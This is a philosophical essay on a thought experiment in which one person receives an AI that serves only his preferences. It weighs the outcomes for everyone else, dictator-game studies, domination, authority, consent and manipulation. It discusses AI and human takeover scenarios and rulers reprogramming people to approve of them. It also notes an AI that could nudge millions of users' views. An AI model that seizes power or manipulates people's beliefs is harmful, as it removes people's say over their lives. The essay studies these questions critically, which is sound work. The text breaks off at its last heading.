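If you only want a good life, and not the best possible universe, the recipient would need only a tiny fraction of his resources to satisfy you. Suppose he keeps almost everything for projects you find pointless and sets aside a millionth of the reachable galaxies, or 20,000 galaxies, for everyone else. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, each of the eight billion people now alive gets about 250,000 stars.

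Forethought gives a similar reason for some optimism. People's wants for themselves usually run out sooner than their wants for others. A second house adds less to your life than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. So even someone with a weak wish to help strangers may spend most of a huge fortune on helping them.

The evidence from rich people is not very encouraging. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent annual return after inflation, that wealth would earn $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of those earnings. They could be saving up to give more later, and some of what they give does strangers little good. But 6 per cent of the reachable universe is 1.2 billion galaxies, so a ruler who gave away only that share could still make everyone extremely rich.

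He might also never stop wanting more. Forethought imagines someone who collects galaxies for their own sake, or who wants more and more shrines to himself. Such a person would always have another use for the last millionth. You could trade with ordinary collectors. In Forethought's example, people with everyday tastes keep the Milky Way and utilitarians take all the other galaxies, so both get nearly everything they want. But if one man has everything, you have nothing to offer him, and how you fare depends entirely on whether he wishes you well.

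### Is a little goodwill enough?

Some optimists think the person whose preferences the AI follows would need to wish you only slightly well. At present, people often don't help strangers they would like to see better off, because helping takes time and money. Suppose a man's goodwill towards you is worth $3 to him, his ill will is worth $2, and helping you would cost him $50. He won't help. If the AI makes helping free, he will, because his goodwill outweighs his ill will. On this view, nearly everyone would make a good ruler, because nearly everyone is at least slightly more kind than cruel.

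But the machine also makes cruelty easier. Suppose the same man's goodwill towards some minority is 2 and his ill will is 3. Today he leaves them alone, because persecuting people is expensive and could land him in prison. With the machine, neither would deter him. So the ruler has to feel more goodwill than ill will towards every group, not just overall, and most people can think of some group towards which they don't. Goodwill can also do harm if it rests on a mistake. In the 1950s, many kind people believed that homosexuality was an illness, and if one of them had received the machine, he might have made every gay person straight.

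Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, makes a more hopeful argument about the very long run. He thinks nearly everyone deeply wants to be among others, to understand them and to work with them on things no one could do alone. They want peers who can surprise them and who have some authority over their own futures, and a ruler who controls everyone completely can't have such peers. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that learning more about people increases your capacity to love them more than it increases your capacity to hate them. He isn't sure how it would turn out. He allows that a Genghis Khan might spend his first two centuries killing, but asks what such a man would want after a thousand years, or a million.

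Most people would find a world of puppets lonely, but the ruler needs only some peers, and he can choose them. A racist could surround himself with clever, surprising, affectionate racists and never miss anyone else. Benson-Tilsen thinks race would gradually stop mattering to such a group, since nobody of another race would be around, and that one day the friends might look at the people they had shut away and wonder why they hadn't invited them in. If that took a thousand years, about forty generations would have lived shut away. Time wouldn't help at all if the ruler killed those people at the start or removed his own need for company.

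Forethought was surprised by how many people who read drafts of its essay expected even a global dictator to work out what is truly good, come to want it, and bring it about. The essay gives reasons to doubt this whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, they may be so strange that a ruler wouldn't care about them or would prefer not to learn them. Even if you suspected that after centuries of thought you would see no reason to favour your own partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. If there are no moral facts, different people have no particular reason to arrive at the same values.

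Dai is even more pessimistic. In "Morality is Scary" (2021), he argued that AI researchers tend to assume that other people resemble moral philosophers, who suspect that their values may be wrong and are willing to think hard about them. He thinks most people take their morality from the groups in which they compete for status, and that such groups can come to admire terrible things. That makes it even harder to say which of a person's preferences a faithful AI should follow. A ruler who needs nobody's approval might still be influenced by status, because people don't want it only for its usefulness, and a ruler who enjoys admiration can pick the people who will admire him.

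The person who gets to choose the world could be worse than a typical person. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a human who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the human would be worse. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas AI companies try to reward their systems only for good behaviour. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects people who seize power to show more of the "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others) than most people do.

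Suppose one person in a hundred is dangerously cruel, and cruel people are twenty times as likely as others to seize the machine. Then the chance that whoever seizes it is cruel is

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare trait can become a serious risk. The recipient hasn't seized anything, so if he is a random person, the chance that he has the trait is still only 1 per cent. It would be higher if the offer tended to reach people who had spent their lives trying to get close to power.

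Davidson calls his comparison a rough note, and it rests more on argument than data. His favourable view of AI is based on the systems of early 2025, and he expected later ones to be trained more on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. He also hopes for better from a human because people are often cruel to get something, and someone who already has everything has less to gain from mistreating others.

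### What people do with power

Economists use the dictator game to study what people do when nobody can stop them. One person gets some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such studies, covering 616 versions of the game. On average, dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent split the money equally and 5 per cent gave it all away.

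A ruler who gave away 28 per cent of the universe would be very generous. But the world gets only one ruler, so the average matters less than the spread, and more than a third of dictators in the game gave nothing. A stranger who receives nothing in the game is no worse off than before, but one who receives nothing from the ruler could lose what he already has, including his home.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List changed the rules so that dictators could take money as well as give it. When they could only give, about seven in ten gave something. When they could also take up to five dollars from the other person, only about one in ten gave anything, and many took all they could. But when both people had worked for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took. So how people use power seems to depend a good deal on whether they think others are entitled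 to what they have. A ruler whose AI produced everything might decide that nobody else was entitled to any of it.

These games last a few minutes and involve small sums, and the players know that a researcher will see the results. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues came a little closer to real leadership in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Their leaders decided what to pay themselves and their followers, and could earn more by reducing the group's total earnings. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. The second study, with 240 participants, tracked leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them as the game went on.

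This is the most worrying laboratory result for the recipient, who may well be honest when he accepts. But it comes from a single study in which the payments were modest and participants had little time to change.

Other evidence that power changes people has not held up well. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Adam Galinsky and colleagues, 2006) found that people who had just written about a time when they held power over someone were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (Charles Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated one of that paper's experiments at about twenty universities and online, and found essentially no effect. A well-known study of 42 people reported that standing in a powerful pose changed their hormones and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried it with 200 people, who said they felt more powerful but showed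 neither change.

These failed replications are very weak evidence about absolute rulers, because remembering a time when you were in charge of something is not much like being in charge of the world. But they do mean that the original experiments aren't proof that power makes people blind to others.

To see the effects of real power, we have to look at real leaders, but bad leaders can be a result of bad times as well as a cause. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, gets round this problem by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so the unusually large changes in growth that followed are evidence that leaders make a difference. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5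 percentage points a year, which would make a country about 16 per cent richer after ten years. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially those with few limits on the leader, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

They found that a country's fortunes depend more on who is in charge when nobody can restrain him. They did not find that autocrats are always worse, since growth sometimes fell after an autocrat died and sometimes rose. The recipient would have fewer restraints than any autocrat in history, so the results would probably vary even more, from much better than any government so far to much worse.

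All of these people had something to fear. Dictators purge their rivals partly to stay in power, which an invulnerable ruler would have no need to do. But fear also restrains people, like the man who disliked a minority but didn't want to go to prison. And some of the worst crimes were not committed to stay in power. A ruler who kills people because he believes they ought not to exist won't stop because he is safe. Nazi Germany went on deporting and murdering Jews even while it was losing the war and badly needed the trains and men for other things.

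Most people with a little power over a stranger treat him neither very well nor very badly, and a sizeable minority give him nothing. It is reasonable to guess that a randomly chosen person given such an AI would let most people live comfortably, since he would give up nothing by doing so. He would be much less likely to treat every group well, and nobody has observed a person who was both all-powerful and perfectly secure.

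### Today's values or tomorrow's

Whether power corrupts the recipient matters less if the AI records his values on the day he accepts and acts only on those. He could grow vain or cruel over the next century, and the AI would still care for people as his younger self wanted. If Bendahan and colleagues are right that power makes people less honest over time, this is a great advantage.

The disadvantage is that he can't improve either. An AI fixed on the morality of 1700, like the one Davis was willing to live with, might still be protecting slavery now. Such an AI would also end Benson-Tilsen's hopes, because even if the ruler came to love the people he had shut away, it would not let them out.

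An AI that follows the recipient's values as they change could let his world improve as he does, but it would also follow him if he changed for the worse. A man surrounded by admirers he chose could come to believe almost anything about himself. Whether this AI is safer for everyone else than one that locks in his current values therefore depends on what he is like at the start. If he is kind and thoughtful, other people have more to lose than to gain from his changing, while if he is cruel, any change is likely to help them. But cruel people seldom think of themselves as cruel, so a cruel recipient may be just as keen to lock in his values as a kind one.

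He could try to have the AI accept only some changes in his preferences. For example, it might accept a change that came from learning a fact or hearing from someone he had harmed, but not one that came from flattery. It could also refuse to do anything irreversible until he understood the consequences and had waited a year. These rules would help a man who is hasty or easily flattered, but they wouldn't protect the victims of a man who understands the harm he would cause and wants it.

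It also leaves him to decide which influences count as learning and which as corruption. A religious ruler might regard doubt as corruption, and an atheist ruler might regard religious conversion the same way. Each would have the AI protect him from coming to share the other's view. Everyone else would have to live with the result, and neither ruler would need to ask what they preferred.

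## Would ruling by your own values be wrong even if the world turned out well?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post about unlimited power, Douglas Reay compared two ways a man might come to live in a house that suits him perfectly. In one, he spends months looking, finds the house and moves in. In the other, well-meaning officials work out that it would suit him and move him there against his will. He gets the same house either way, but most people would say that the officials have wronged him.

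The recipient could do something similar to everybody. Suppose nobody in his world is poor or ill, people have friends and interesting work, and most of them would have picked a world much like it for themselves. There is little to complain about in the results, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to his rule.

Several philosophers think there is a sound objection to ruling by your own values even if the world turns out well, but they disagree about what it is. You can tell their arguments apart by applying each one to someone who accepts the AI, locks it away and never uses it. This person interferes with nobody but could still quickly rearrange everyone's life.

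### A father to everyone

In his 1793 essay "Theory and Practice", Immanuel Kant described a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats small children. The government decides what will make them happy, and they can only hope that it means well. Kant thought this the greatest despotism imaginable. He held that nobody may force other people to be happy in his way, even if his way would work. In his view, people may look for happiness however they see fit, as long as they leave others equally free to do the same.

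This argument depends on the premise that adults can set their own purposes, and that anyone who does this for them wrongs them, even if he does it well. A father may choose for a three-year-old because she can't yet choose for herself. Kant didn't base an adult's right to choose on being good at choosing, so an AI wouldn't gain the right to choose for adults by knowing far more than they do, perhaps by a wider margin than the father's over his daughter. A man who keeps losing money on racehorses still has purposes of his own, even if a machine would be better at achieving them.

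The man with the cupboard is unlike the fatherly ruler Kant objected to, because he doesn't require anyone to be happy in his way. Kant's complaint may not apply to a recipient who cures people who ask and leaves everyone else alone. Kant also thought a monarch could make just laws without an assembly, by asking whether a whole people could possibly have agreed to each one. The recipient could apply the same test by himself.

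But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant also described freedom as independence from being constrained by another person's choice, and said everyone has a right to it from birth. Some of his readers take this to mean that you can lose your independence to someone who never acts against you.

### The machine in the cupboard

Philip Pettit defended that idea in *Republicanism* (1997). He asks you to imagine a slave whose kind master lets her do whatever she likes. Pettit thinks she is plainly not free, because her master could interfere whenever he felt like it and nobody could stop him. Pettit calls her condition domination, and he defines freedom as the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference.

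Domination often changes how people behave. The slave learns to watch her master's moods and laugh at his jokes. If people knew about the cupboard, few would want to give its owner a parking ticket or criticize his novel. But Pettit would object even if they had all forgotten about it. He thinks your freedom depends on what someone could do to you unchecked, not on how likely they are to do it. The man with the cupboard therefore dominates everyone on Earth. Being nice or promising never to open it wouldn't change this, because he still could.

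Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think probability can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. She can go to market or insult her master, but if she insults him, he will probably keep her from the market. So she lacks many combinations of actions that a free woman has. On this account, if there were no chance that the master would interfere, whatever she did, he would take no freedom from her. Someone certain that the cupboard would stay locked could likewise say that its owner takes no freedom from anyone.

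The example of slavery may also prove less than it seems to. The law lets even a kind master sell his slave, and it requires other people to return her if she runs away. You may be reacting to those laws as well as to the master's unused power.

Thomas Simpson raised a different problem in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017). Enough of your neighbours could always band together and overpower you, and no institution can rule this out, because institutions consist of people who could join in. If the mere ability to overpower someone is enough for domination, everybody seems to be dominated already. A defender of Pettit can answer that a mob that hasn't formed isn't an agent, so it can't dominate you. Whether or not this answer rescues Pettit's account of ordinary politics, the offer is an unusually clear case of domination, because the recipient is a single person who already exists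 and needs no one else to join him.

### Being right and being in charge

A dietician may know much better than you what you should eat, but she can't order you to eat it. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that political experts are in the same position. He is willing to grant that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule.

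One argument against ruling by your own values, even if the world turned out well, rests on the premise that nobody may command or coerce others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so even if one religion were true and its priests knew it, they couldn't use that to justify ruling unbelievers. Likewise, someone given such an AI can't justify his rule by saying that his values are right, even if they are. The argument depends heavily on who counts as reasonable, because a ruler who got to decide that could dismiss every objection to his rule.

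Estlund's argument barely applies to the cupboard, since its owner gives no orders and coerces no one. A harder case is a ruler who never gives orders but changes what people are able to do. Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, describes how computer systems already govern people this way, by making unwanted actions impossible, whereas a law would punish them. When users of a virtual world run by Meta complained of harassment, the company put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar so that nobody could grope another, rather than relying on penalties. The recipient could run the real world in the same way. He wouldn't need to forbid duelling if he made swords go soft whenever anyone swung them in anger.

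You can't disobey a ruler like that, and he never has to threaten you. Estlund's question still seems to apply to him. If an expert needs more than knowledge before he may order you not to fight a duel, he surely needs more than knowledge before he may make it impossible for you to fight one.

One of Estlund's examples may support the recipient's case. After a plane crash, a flight attendant takes charge and tells a passenger to help the injured, but he refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong and therefore doesn't release him from obeying her. If the machine could save people who are dying, perhaps anyone who refuses to accept the recipient's authority is behaving like that passenger. This seems a good argument for letting the recipient distribute cures. But the flight attendant's authority lasts only as long as the emergency and covers only what it requires,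 not matters such as whom the survivors marry.

### Somebody above you

Niko Kolodny argues in "Rule Over None" (2014), and later in *The Pecking Order* (2023), that people have a special complaint against being beneath another person. A hurricane can flatten your house, and you can do nothing to it in return, but it isn't your superior. His premise is that standing below someone in a lasting hierarchy is objectionable in itself, apart from anything that happens to you there. Lazar similarly argues that if one person has power over another and not the other way round, the two aren't equals, however well the more powerful one behaves.

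Officials in a democracy also have power over you, but this is easier to accept because you have as much say as anyone else in who holds the office, the official can lose it, and she has to obey the same laws as everyone else. None of this would be true of the recipient. Lazar measures power by how much someone can do to you, how much of your life it covers, and how many people they can do it to. The recipient's power would be as great as possible on all three measures.

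The man with the cupboard is everyone's superior, provided they know what is in it. Suppose he has never told anyone. His boss shouts at him, he pays his fines, and his neighbours think he is dull. The inequality of power is the same as before, and Pettit would say that he dominates them all. But it is harder to see him as above them in a hierarchy, since nobody defers to him.

If equality is all you care about, you could restore it by destroying the machine and letting people go on dying of cancer. Kolodny doesn't claim that a complaint about hierarchy outweighs everything else, and it would be very hard to believe that it outweighs preventing those deaths.

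### Does it matter who rules if they rule well?

Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known defences of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her instructions than by working things out yourself. For example, you already have reason not to poison yourself, and you will probably be safer if you follow the pharmacist's dosage instructions. She helps you do what you had reason to do anyway, so obeying her isn't a surrender.

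On this view, the same government can have more authority over some people than over others. Raz thought that an expert on drugs might not have to defer to the government about which drugs are safe, although most people should. But if the AI knows more than every expert about every subject, it might have authority over everyone about nearly everything. Raz limits authority to matters in which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for yourself, and choosing a husband or wife is probably not one of them.

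A bigger difficulty for the recipient is that the AI acts on his preferences, while Raz held that an authority should base its instructions on reasons that already apply to the people who have to follow them. If the recipient happens to want what those people have reason to do, they may do well to obey him, but only their own reasons justify this. So Raz's theory supports him only so far as he doesn't rule by his own values.

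Richard Arneson more directly defends judging rule by its results. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. He thinks you should have power over others only if that leads to the best results, and he counts respect for people's rights among those results. Democracy needs the same kind of defence, because if you vote for a law that I oppose and it passes, you have helped to force me to obey it. On this view, the recipient should rule if no available alternative would turn out as well.

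Arneson would object to the owner leaving people to die when he could save them, not to the cupboard itself.

An instrumentalist, who judges political power purely by its results, can also explain why the kindly master bothers people. Real masters seldom stayed kind, so people learned to distrust them, and that distrust may persist even when a philosopher stipulates that this master will never change. This may well explain part of the reaction. It is less convincing as an explanation of the case of the man and his house, because people seem to mind the forced move even when they are sure he will like the place.

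Perhaps choosing your own home is part of what makes it good to live in. Tasioulas (2022) argues more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, that people live well by taking part in worthwhile activities, and that merely receiving good things can't replace this. He also thinks how people reach a decision can matter apart from what they decide. If you might have cancer, you want the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a computer makes it. But if a robot judge sends you to prison, you lose something even if its sentences are less biased than a human's, because a human judge is a fellow citizen who lives under the same laws and has to answer for her decisions.

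An instrumentalist can accept most of this by counting participation as one of the results. The recipient should then let people decide many things, from the layout of their streets to their criminal law. He could give them elections and juries and never overrule them. But Tasioulas values democratic participation partly because it affirms that citizens are free and equal. It's doubtful that these elections would do that, since everyone would know their votes counted only because one man let them.

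Lazar thinks that the good people do with power can outweigh the objections to their having it but can't remove them. To remove them, the right people must also exercise the power in the right way. When governments wanted to use smartphones to trace people who had been near someone with COVID-19, they had to work with software that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a system that protected privacy but didn't let health officials build a central record of contacts. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that decision for their own citizens.

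In the same comments, Reay tried to work out how much good it would take to outweigh the loss of a say. He supposed that letting humanity decide for itself would delay utopia by three weeks. With seven billion people who each live for 70 years, about 6 million die in that time, and if each loses a whole lifetime, the loss is about 400 million years of life. The delay is just worth it if half of all people would each give up six weeks of life for a share in the decision, since that also adds up to about 400 million years.

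Another commenter pointed out that the machine might let people live for a thousand years. Each death would then take away far more years of life, and half of humanity would have to be willing to give up about 86 weeks each. The people who die during the delay may also not be the ones who wanted a say. Figures like these make it hard to believe that no amount of good could outweigh the objections, but they justify only what is needed to achieve that good. If the recipient could cure everyone without deciding anything else for them, saving those lives wouldn't entitle him to decide the rest, however many he saved.

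### Everybody approves

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Billy Brown, complained that whichever utopia you create, everyone who wanted a different one will hate you. Uni, who wanted later preferences to count for more than present ones, suggested that you could make everyone permanently happy and reprogram their minds to approve of whatever you do, so that nobody would hate you or complain.

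Someone replied that blowing up the Earth would also stop all complaints. Most people would oppose either plan if you asked them beforehand.

People's approval of a world is normally evidence that it is good. Suppose you think the recipient's world is as likely to be bad as good, and that people who make up their own minds have a 90 per cent chance of approving of a good world and a 10 per cent chance of approving of a bad one. If you then learn that they approve, the probability that the world is good rises from 50 to 90 per cent. But if the recipient has reprogrammed them, they will approve whether the world is good or bad, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

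Consent also gives permission, which evidence can't do. If you agree to lend me your car, I may drive it, even if lending it to me is a bad idea. But if I grab your hand and make it sign the agreement, the permission comes only from me. Bernard Williams generalized this in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) with the principle that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the power itself produced that acceptance.

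Uni compared reprogramming someone who hates you to stopping a suicide. You override what the person wants now so that he can think again. But a man you pull back from a bridge can still decide later that you should have left him alone, while Uni's ruler would make sure that nobody ever reached that conclusion.

It may sometimes be right to change a person's mind by force. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. Your only weapon is a dart with a drug that would make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, but only because of what the man is about to do. It would be wrong to use it on a peaceful neighbour just because her values differed from yours. The example gives the AI's recipient a reason to stop murderers, but not to change people who merely dislike his world.

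Approval after the fact can be genuine. A woman arrives at hospital unconscious, and when she wakes up she thanks the surgeon for saving her life. Her approval is genuine because the surgeon did nothing to change her opinions, and she would have been furious if he had removed the wrong kidney.

But even genuine gratitude may come too late to justify what was done. Suppose another patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons and her doctors give her one anyway. Years later she loses her faith and is glad to be alive. She has good reason to be glad, but the doctors still had no right to override her refusal. Similarly, the recipient may be sure that people will thank him one day, and he may be right, but that doesn't entitle him to go ahead if they refuse now.

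### Gentler ways of changing minds

Most rulers who want approval try to persuade people. Persuasion changes the brain too, so we need a reason to think it's better than reprogramming. Carlsmith says he is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain directly, the way engineers adjust an AI when they train it. He thinks it matters whether you agreed to the conversation, understood what it might do to you and could walk away.

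Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, makes a similar distinction. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not manipulation, which Anthropic defines as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. The agreement with Carlsmith isn't independent support, because he works for Anthropic and helped write the constitution, as he explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

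Manipulation makes people's approval weaker evidence that a world is good, but not always worthless. In the earlier example, suppose propaganda raises the chance that people approve of a bad world from 10 to 60 per cent, while their chance of approving of a good one stays at 90. If you hear that they approve, the probability that the world is good is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. You have learned a little, but much less than if they had made up their own minds.

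A ruler could also get the approval he wanted without manipulating anyone in the ordinary sense. Everything Ruth learned was true, but her conclusions depended on which lesson came first. A ruler who can predict her reactions only has to choose the order of her lessons. If he did this for eight billion people, most of them might come to share his views after honest and careful thought, and he would not have lied to any of them.

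Changing each person's mind very slightly can have a large effect when it happens to many people. Lazar gives the example of someone who can slightly influence every voter in an evenly divided country. If 100 million people vote and one in 200 of those on one side switches to the other, 250,000 people switch and the side they join wins by half a million votes. Anthropic has a similar worry about Claude, which talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

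No society could pass a test that ruled out all influence on people's values, because parents and schools shape everyone. But a girl who grows up in a socialist family can read conservative newspapers, and her parents don't choose her friends at university. If she is still a socialist at forty, that is some evidence for socialism, or at least for the strength of her parents' arguments. It would be much weaker evidence if her parents had owned all the newspapers and chosen all her friends. So the recipient should give more weight to people's approval the less control he has over what they hear, and very little if his AI answers all their questions.

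A company that trains an AI for millions of people faces a small version of this problem. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. It also asks Claude to weigh legitimate authority and people's right to self-determination, while the AI in the offer has no comparable safeguards for other people.

Unlike a contractor, however, Anthropic wrote its own safety code and decides where it applies. The current version of *Claude's Constitution* covers its general-access models, and Anthropic says there that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of the businesses that use Claude, and the businesses' instructions over those of individual users. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is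 Not the Law*, argue that calling the document a constitution may obscure who has power over the AI and who is accountable for it. Even if every rule in it were good, Lazar would still ask who had the authority to make those rules.

### People who don't exist yet

A ruler who lives long enough won't need to change anyone's mind, because he can make sure later generations share his values from the start. Hanson called people who want this kind of control "value totalitarians" in his 2012 reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's essay "Intelligence Explosion". Muehlhauser and Salamon feared that machines with the wrong goals would destroy what people care about, and they wanted the world to slow down until somebody knew how to build machines with stable and desirable goals.

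Hanson thought this was an old quarrel between generations. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. But values have changed faster as human power has grown faster, so people now live to see more powerful descendants whose values they dislike. Hanson's value totalitarian will hold back growth of every kind until he is sure of controlling what his descendants care about, much as a political totalitarian will sacrifice economic growth to keep control of society. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would need. He also pointed out that people are revolted by brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can't question what they learned. Even so, he admitted that the idea deserved consideration.

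A reply posted with Hanson's comment says that you could call a nuclear weapon our child too, but that wouldn't be a reason to treat it like one. It adds that whoever builds an AI has to give it some goals, and choosing friendly ones is no more like brainwashing than choosing unfriendly ones. This is a good answer about machines that feel nothing, but it is less help to the recipient, who would have the same power over human children.

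C. S. Lewis worried about this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation that learns to give its descendants whatever values it likes, so that a few hundred "conditioners" rule over billions of later people. Traditional teachers passed on a morality they also had to obey, like old birds teaching young ones to fly, whereas the conditioners stand outside morality and treat the young as a farmer treats poultry. Lewis thought that only an objective moral law, binding on rulers and ruled alike, could keep their rule from being tyranny.

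Carlsmith thinks Lewis failed to distinguish creating someone with particular values from changing the values of someone who already exists. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will care only about paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty. Creating Bob is different from breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain, because Bob had no earlier values for you to override. His values come partly from you, but everyone's values come from somewhere. He can think as long as he likes before he acts, nobody is threatening him, and he is no less free because you knew what he would choose.

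This seems right about Bob, but Carlsmith doesn't think it settles the matter. He imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. No copy can complain that he would have been better off with other values, because without the dictator's choice he wouldn't exist. Their loyalty isn't evidence in the dictator's favour either, since he chose them for it. Pettit can say that the dictator dominates the copies while he holds power. But if he dies and his machine stops working, nobody dominates them, although they will live by his values for as long as they exist. If he has still wronged someone, it is most likely the people who were alive when he took over. He denied them any influence over what came next, though they had as much claim to it as he did.

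The recipient might answer that he isn't like this dictator, because he values tolerance. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that human values include giving some weight to what others want, even when you don't want it yourself. (Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.) He describes a group of kind, law-abiding people who are unusual only in spending their money on paperclips, which they keep in boxes stacked in their gardens. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector or a Mormon, though they would step in if someone were torturing children. A recipient with ordinary liberal values could therefore rule by those values and still let people live in ways he found pointless.

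Tolerance would make the recipient's world much better to live in, but it wouldn't answer Pettit's objection. People would be free to stack paperclips only because their ruler approved of tolerance, just as the slave was free to go to market only because her master was kind. Carlsmith himself says that tolerance doesn't fully remove the worry about controlling future values. It also gives the recipient little guidance about whom to create. He could fully tolerate the paperclip collectors and still arrange for there to be no more of them after this generation.

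The recipient can't avoid all influence over later generations. Carlsmith notes that small children don't yet have settled values for a parent to respect, so anyone who raises a child has to shape her to some extent. Carlsmith also sees no reason to think chance and natural selection would always shape her better. But two parents shape only a few children, and those children later meet people their parents would never have chosen. A girl who grows up singing hymns may fall in love with an atheist, but she will never meet one if the recipient has arranged for everyone to share his faith.

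## Is refusing the power any better?

If ruling by your own values wrongs people, you could avoid wronging them by turning the offer down, or by accepting it and doing nothing with the power, like the man with the cupboard. But either way, people you could have saved will suffer and die, and if you refuse the machine, someone worse may take it.

### Doing nothing with the power

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky begins his case against the null action with an old argument about God, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. It says that God isn't all-powerful if he wants to prevent evil but can't, and is malevolent if he can but doesn't want to. Someone who takes the null action could prevent evil and doesn't, so Yudkowsky says such a person has "instantly become a malevolent God" who condemns the dying to death. He quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig: "Refusing to bet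 is like refusing to allow time to pass."

Yudkowsky then takes much of this back. He asks whether the holder of the power is responsible for every sin anyone commits from then on, and answers "yes and no", since murderers are still responsible for their murders. He thinks calling inaction a way of taking over the world would stretch the ordinary meaning of the words. If someone does nothing because he doesn't trust himself not to destroy the world, Yudkowsky says he did the right thing.

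A few days earlier, he had also rejected the idea that choosing not to control people is a form of control. He compared it to calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. So his complaint about the null action must be that it leaves people sick when somebody could have cured them, not that it is a form of control.

The concession to people who distrust themselves matters because Epicurus was talking about a God who knows what would help, whereas the recipient may not. That uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for not redesigning marriage, but a much worse one for leaving a child ill with leukaemia, because he can be fairly sure that she would be better off without it. To justify leaving her ill, he would have to think that curing her would lead him to do something terrible. That isn't absurd, since a recovering alcoholic may refuse a single glass of wine for the same reason,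 but the recipient would need some evidence that this is true of him.

### Letting people die

The man with the cupboard might say that he hasn't killed anyone. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let him die, and Philippa Foot defended a distinction of this kind in "Killing and Letting Die" (1985). Suppose you are driving to save five people from drowning. If you pass one person who needs rescuing, you may drive on. But if someone lies trapped on the road and you can reach the five only by running him over, you have to stop. In both cases, driving on would save five people and leave one dead, so the difference seems to lie in what you do to the one.

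James Rachels doubted that the distinction matters in itself. In "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975), he imagined a man, Smith, who drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another man, Jones, goes into the bathroom meaning to drown his own cousin for the same reason, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Hardly anyone thinks Jones behaved better than Smith.

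You can accept both verdicts. Foot's driver leaves one person to die because she is on her way to save five others, whereas Jones could have saved the boy by lifting his head out of the water. The man with the cupboard has better motives than Jones, but helping would be just as easy for him. Peter Singer argued in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) that you ought to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond even if it ruins your clothes. With unlimited power, you could save people without even that sacrifice. More than a hundred people die every minute, and not having killed them is a weak reason for letting them die.

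The distinction is more useful when helping some people means doing something to others. An AI with unlimited power could cure people without taking anything from anyone, but the finite version might need land and electricity that belong to people who don't want to give them up. Taking these by force is closer to driving over the man on the road. So the null action is hardest to defend where people want help and nobody loses by it, and gets easier to defend as the help starts to involve ruling people.

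### Turning the offer down

Someone who declines the offer is in a different position from the man with the cupboard, who could save the people dying today, chooses not to, and will face the same choice tomorrow. Once you decline, you can't save them any more than your neighbours can, but you knew this when you declined. A lifeguard who gives away his boat the night before a storm can't excuse himself the next day by saying he had no way to reach anyone. Yudkowsky similarly argues that you are responsible for the consequences of leaving the decision to others.

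Declining has two advantages. You don't dominate anyone, and you can't change your mind later. If you distrust yourself, you have more reason to decline than to accept the AI and leave it unused, because you might give in and use it at a bad moment. However, as long as you keep it, nobody else has it.

Much therefore depends on what happens to the machine when you say no. If your refusal destroys it, the world goes on as before, with its wars, illnesses and elections. If the person making the offer then makes it to your neighbour, you may have given your neighbour the power.

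### Somebody else will take it

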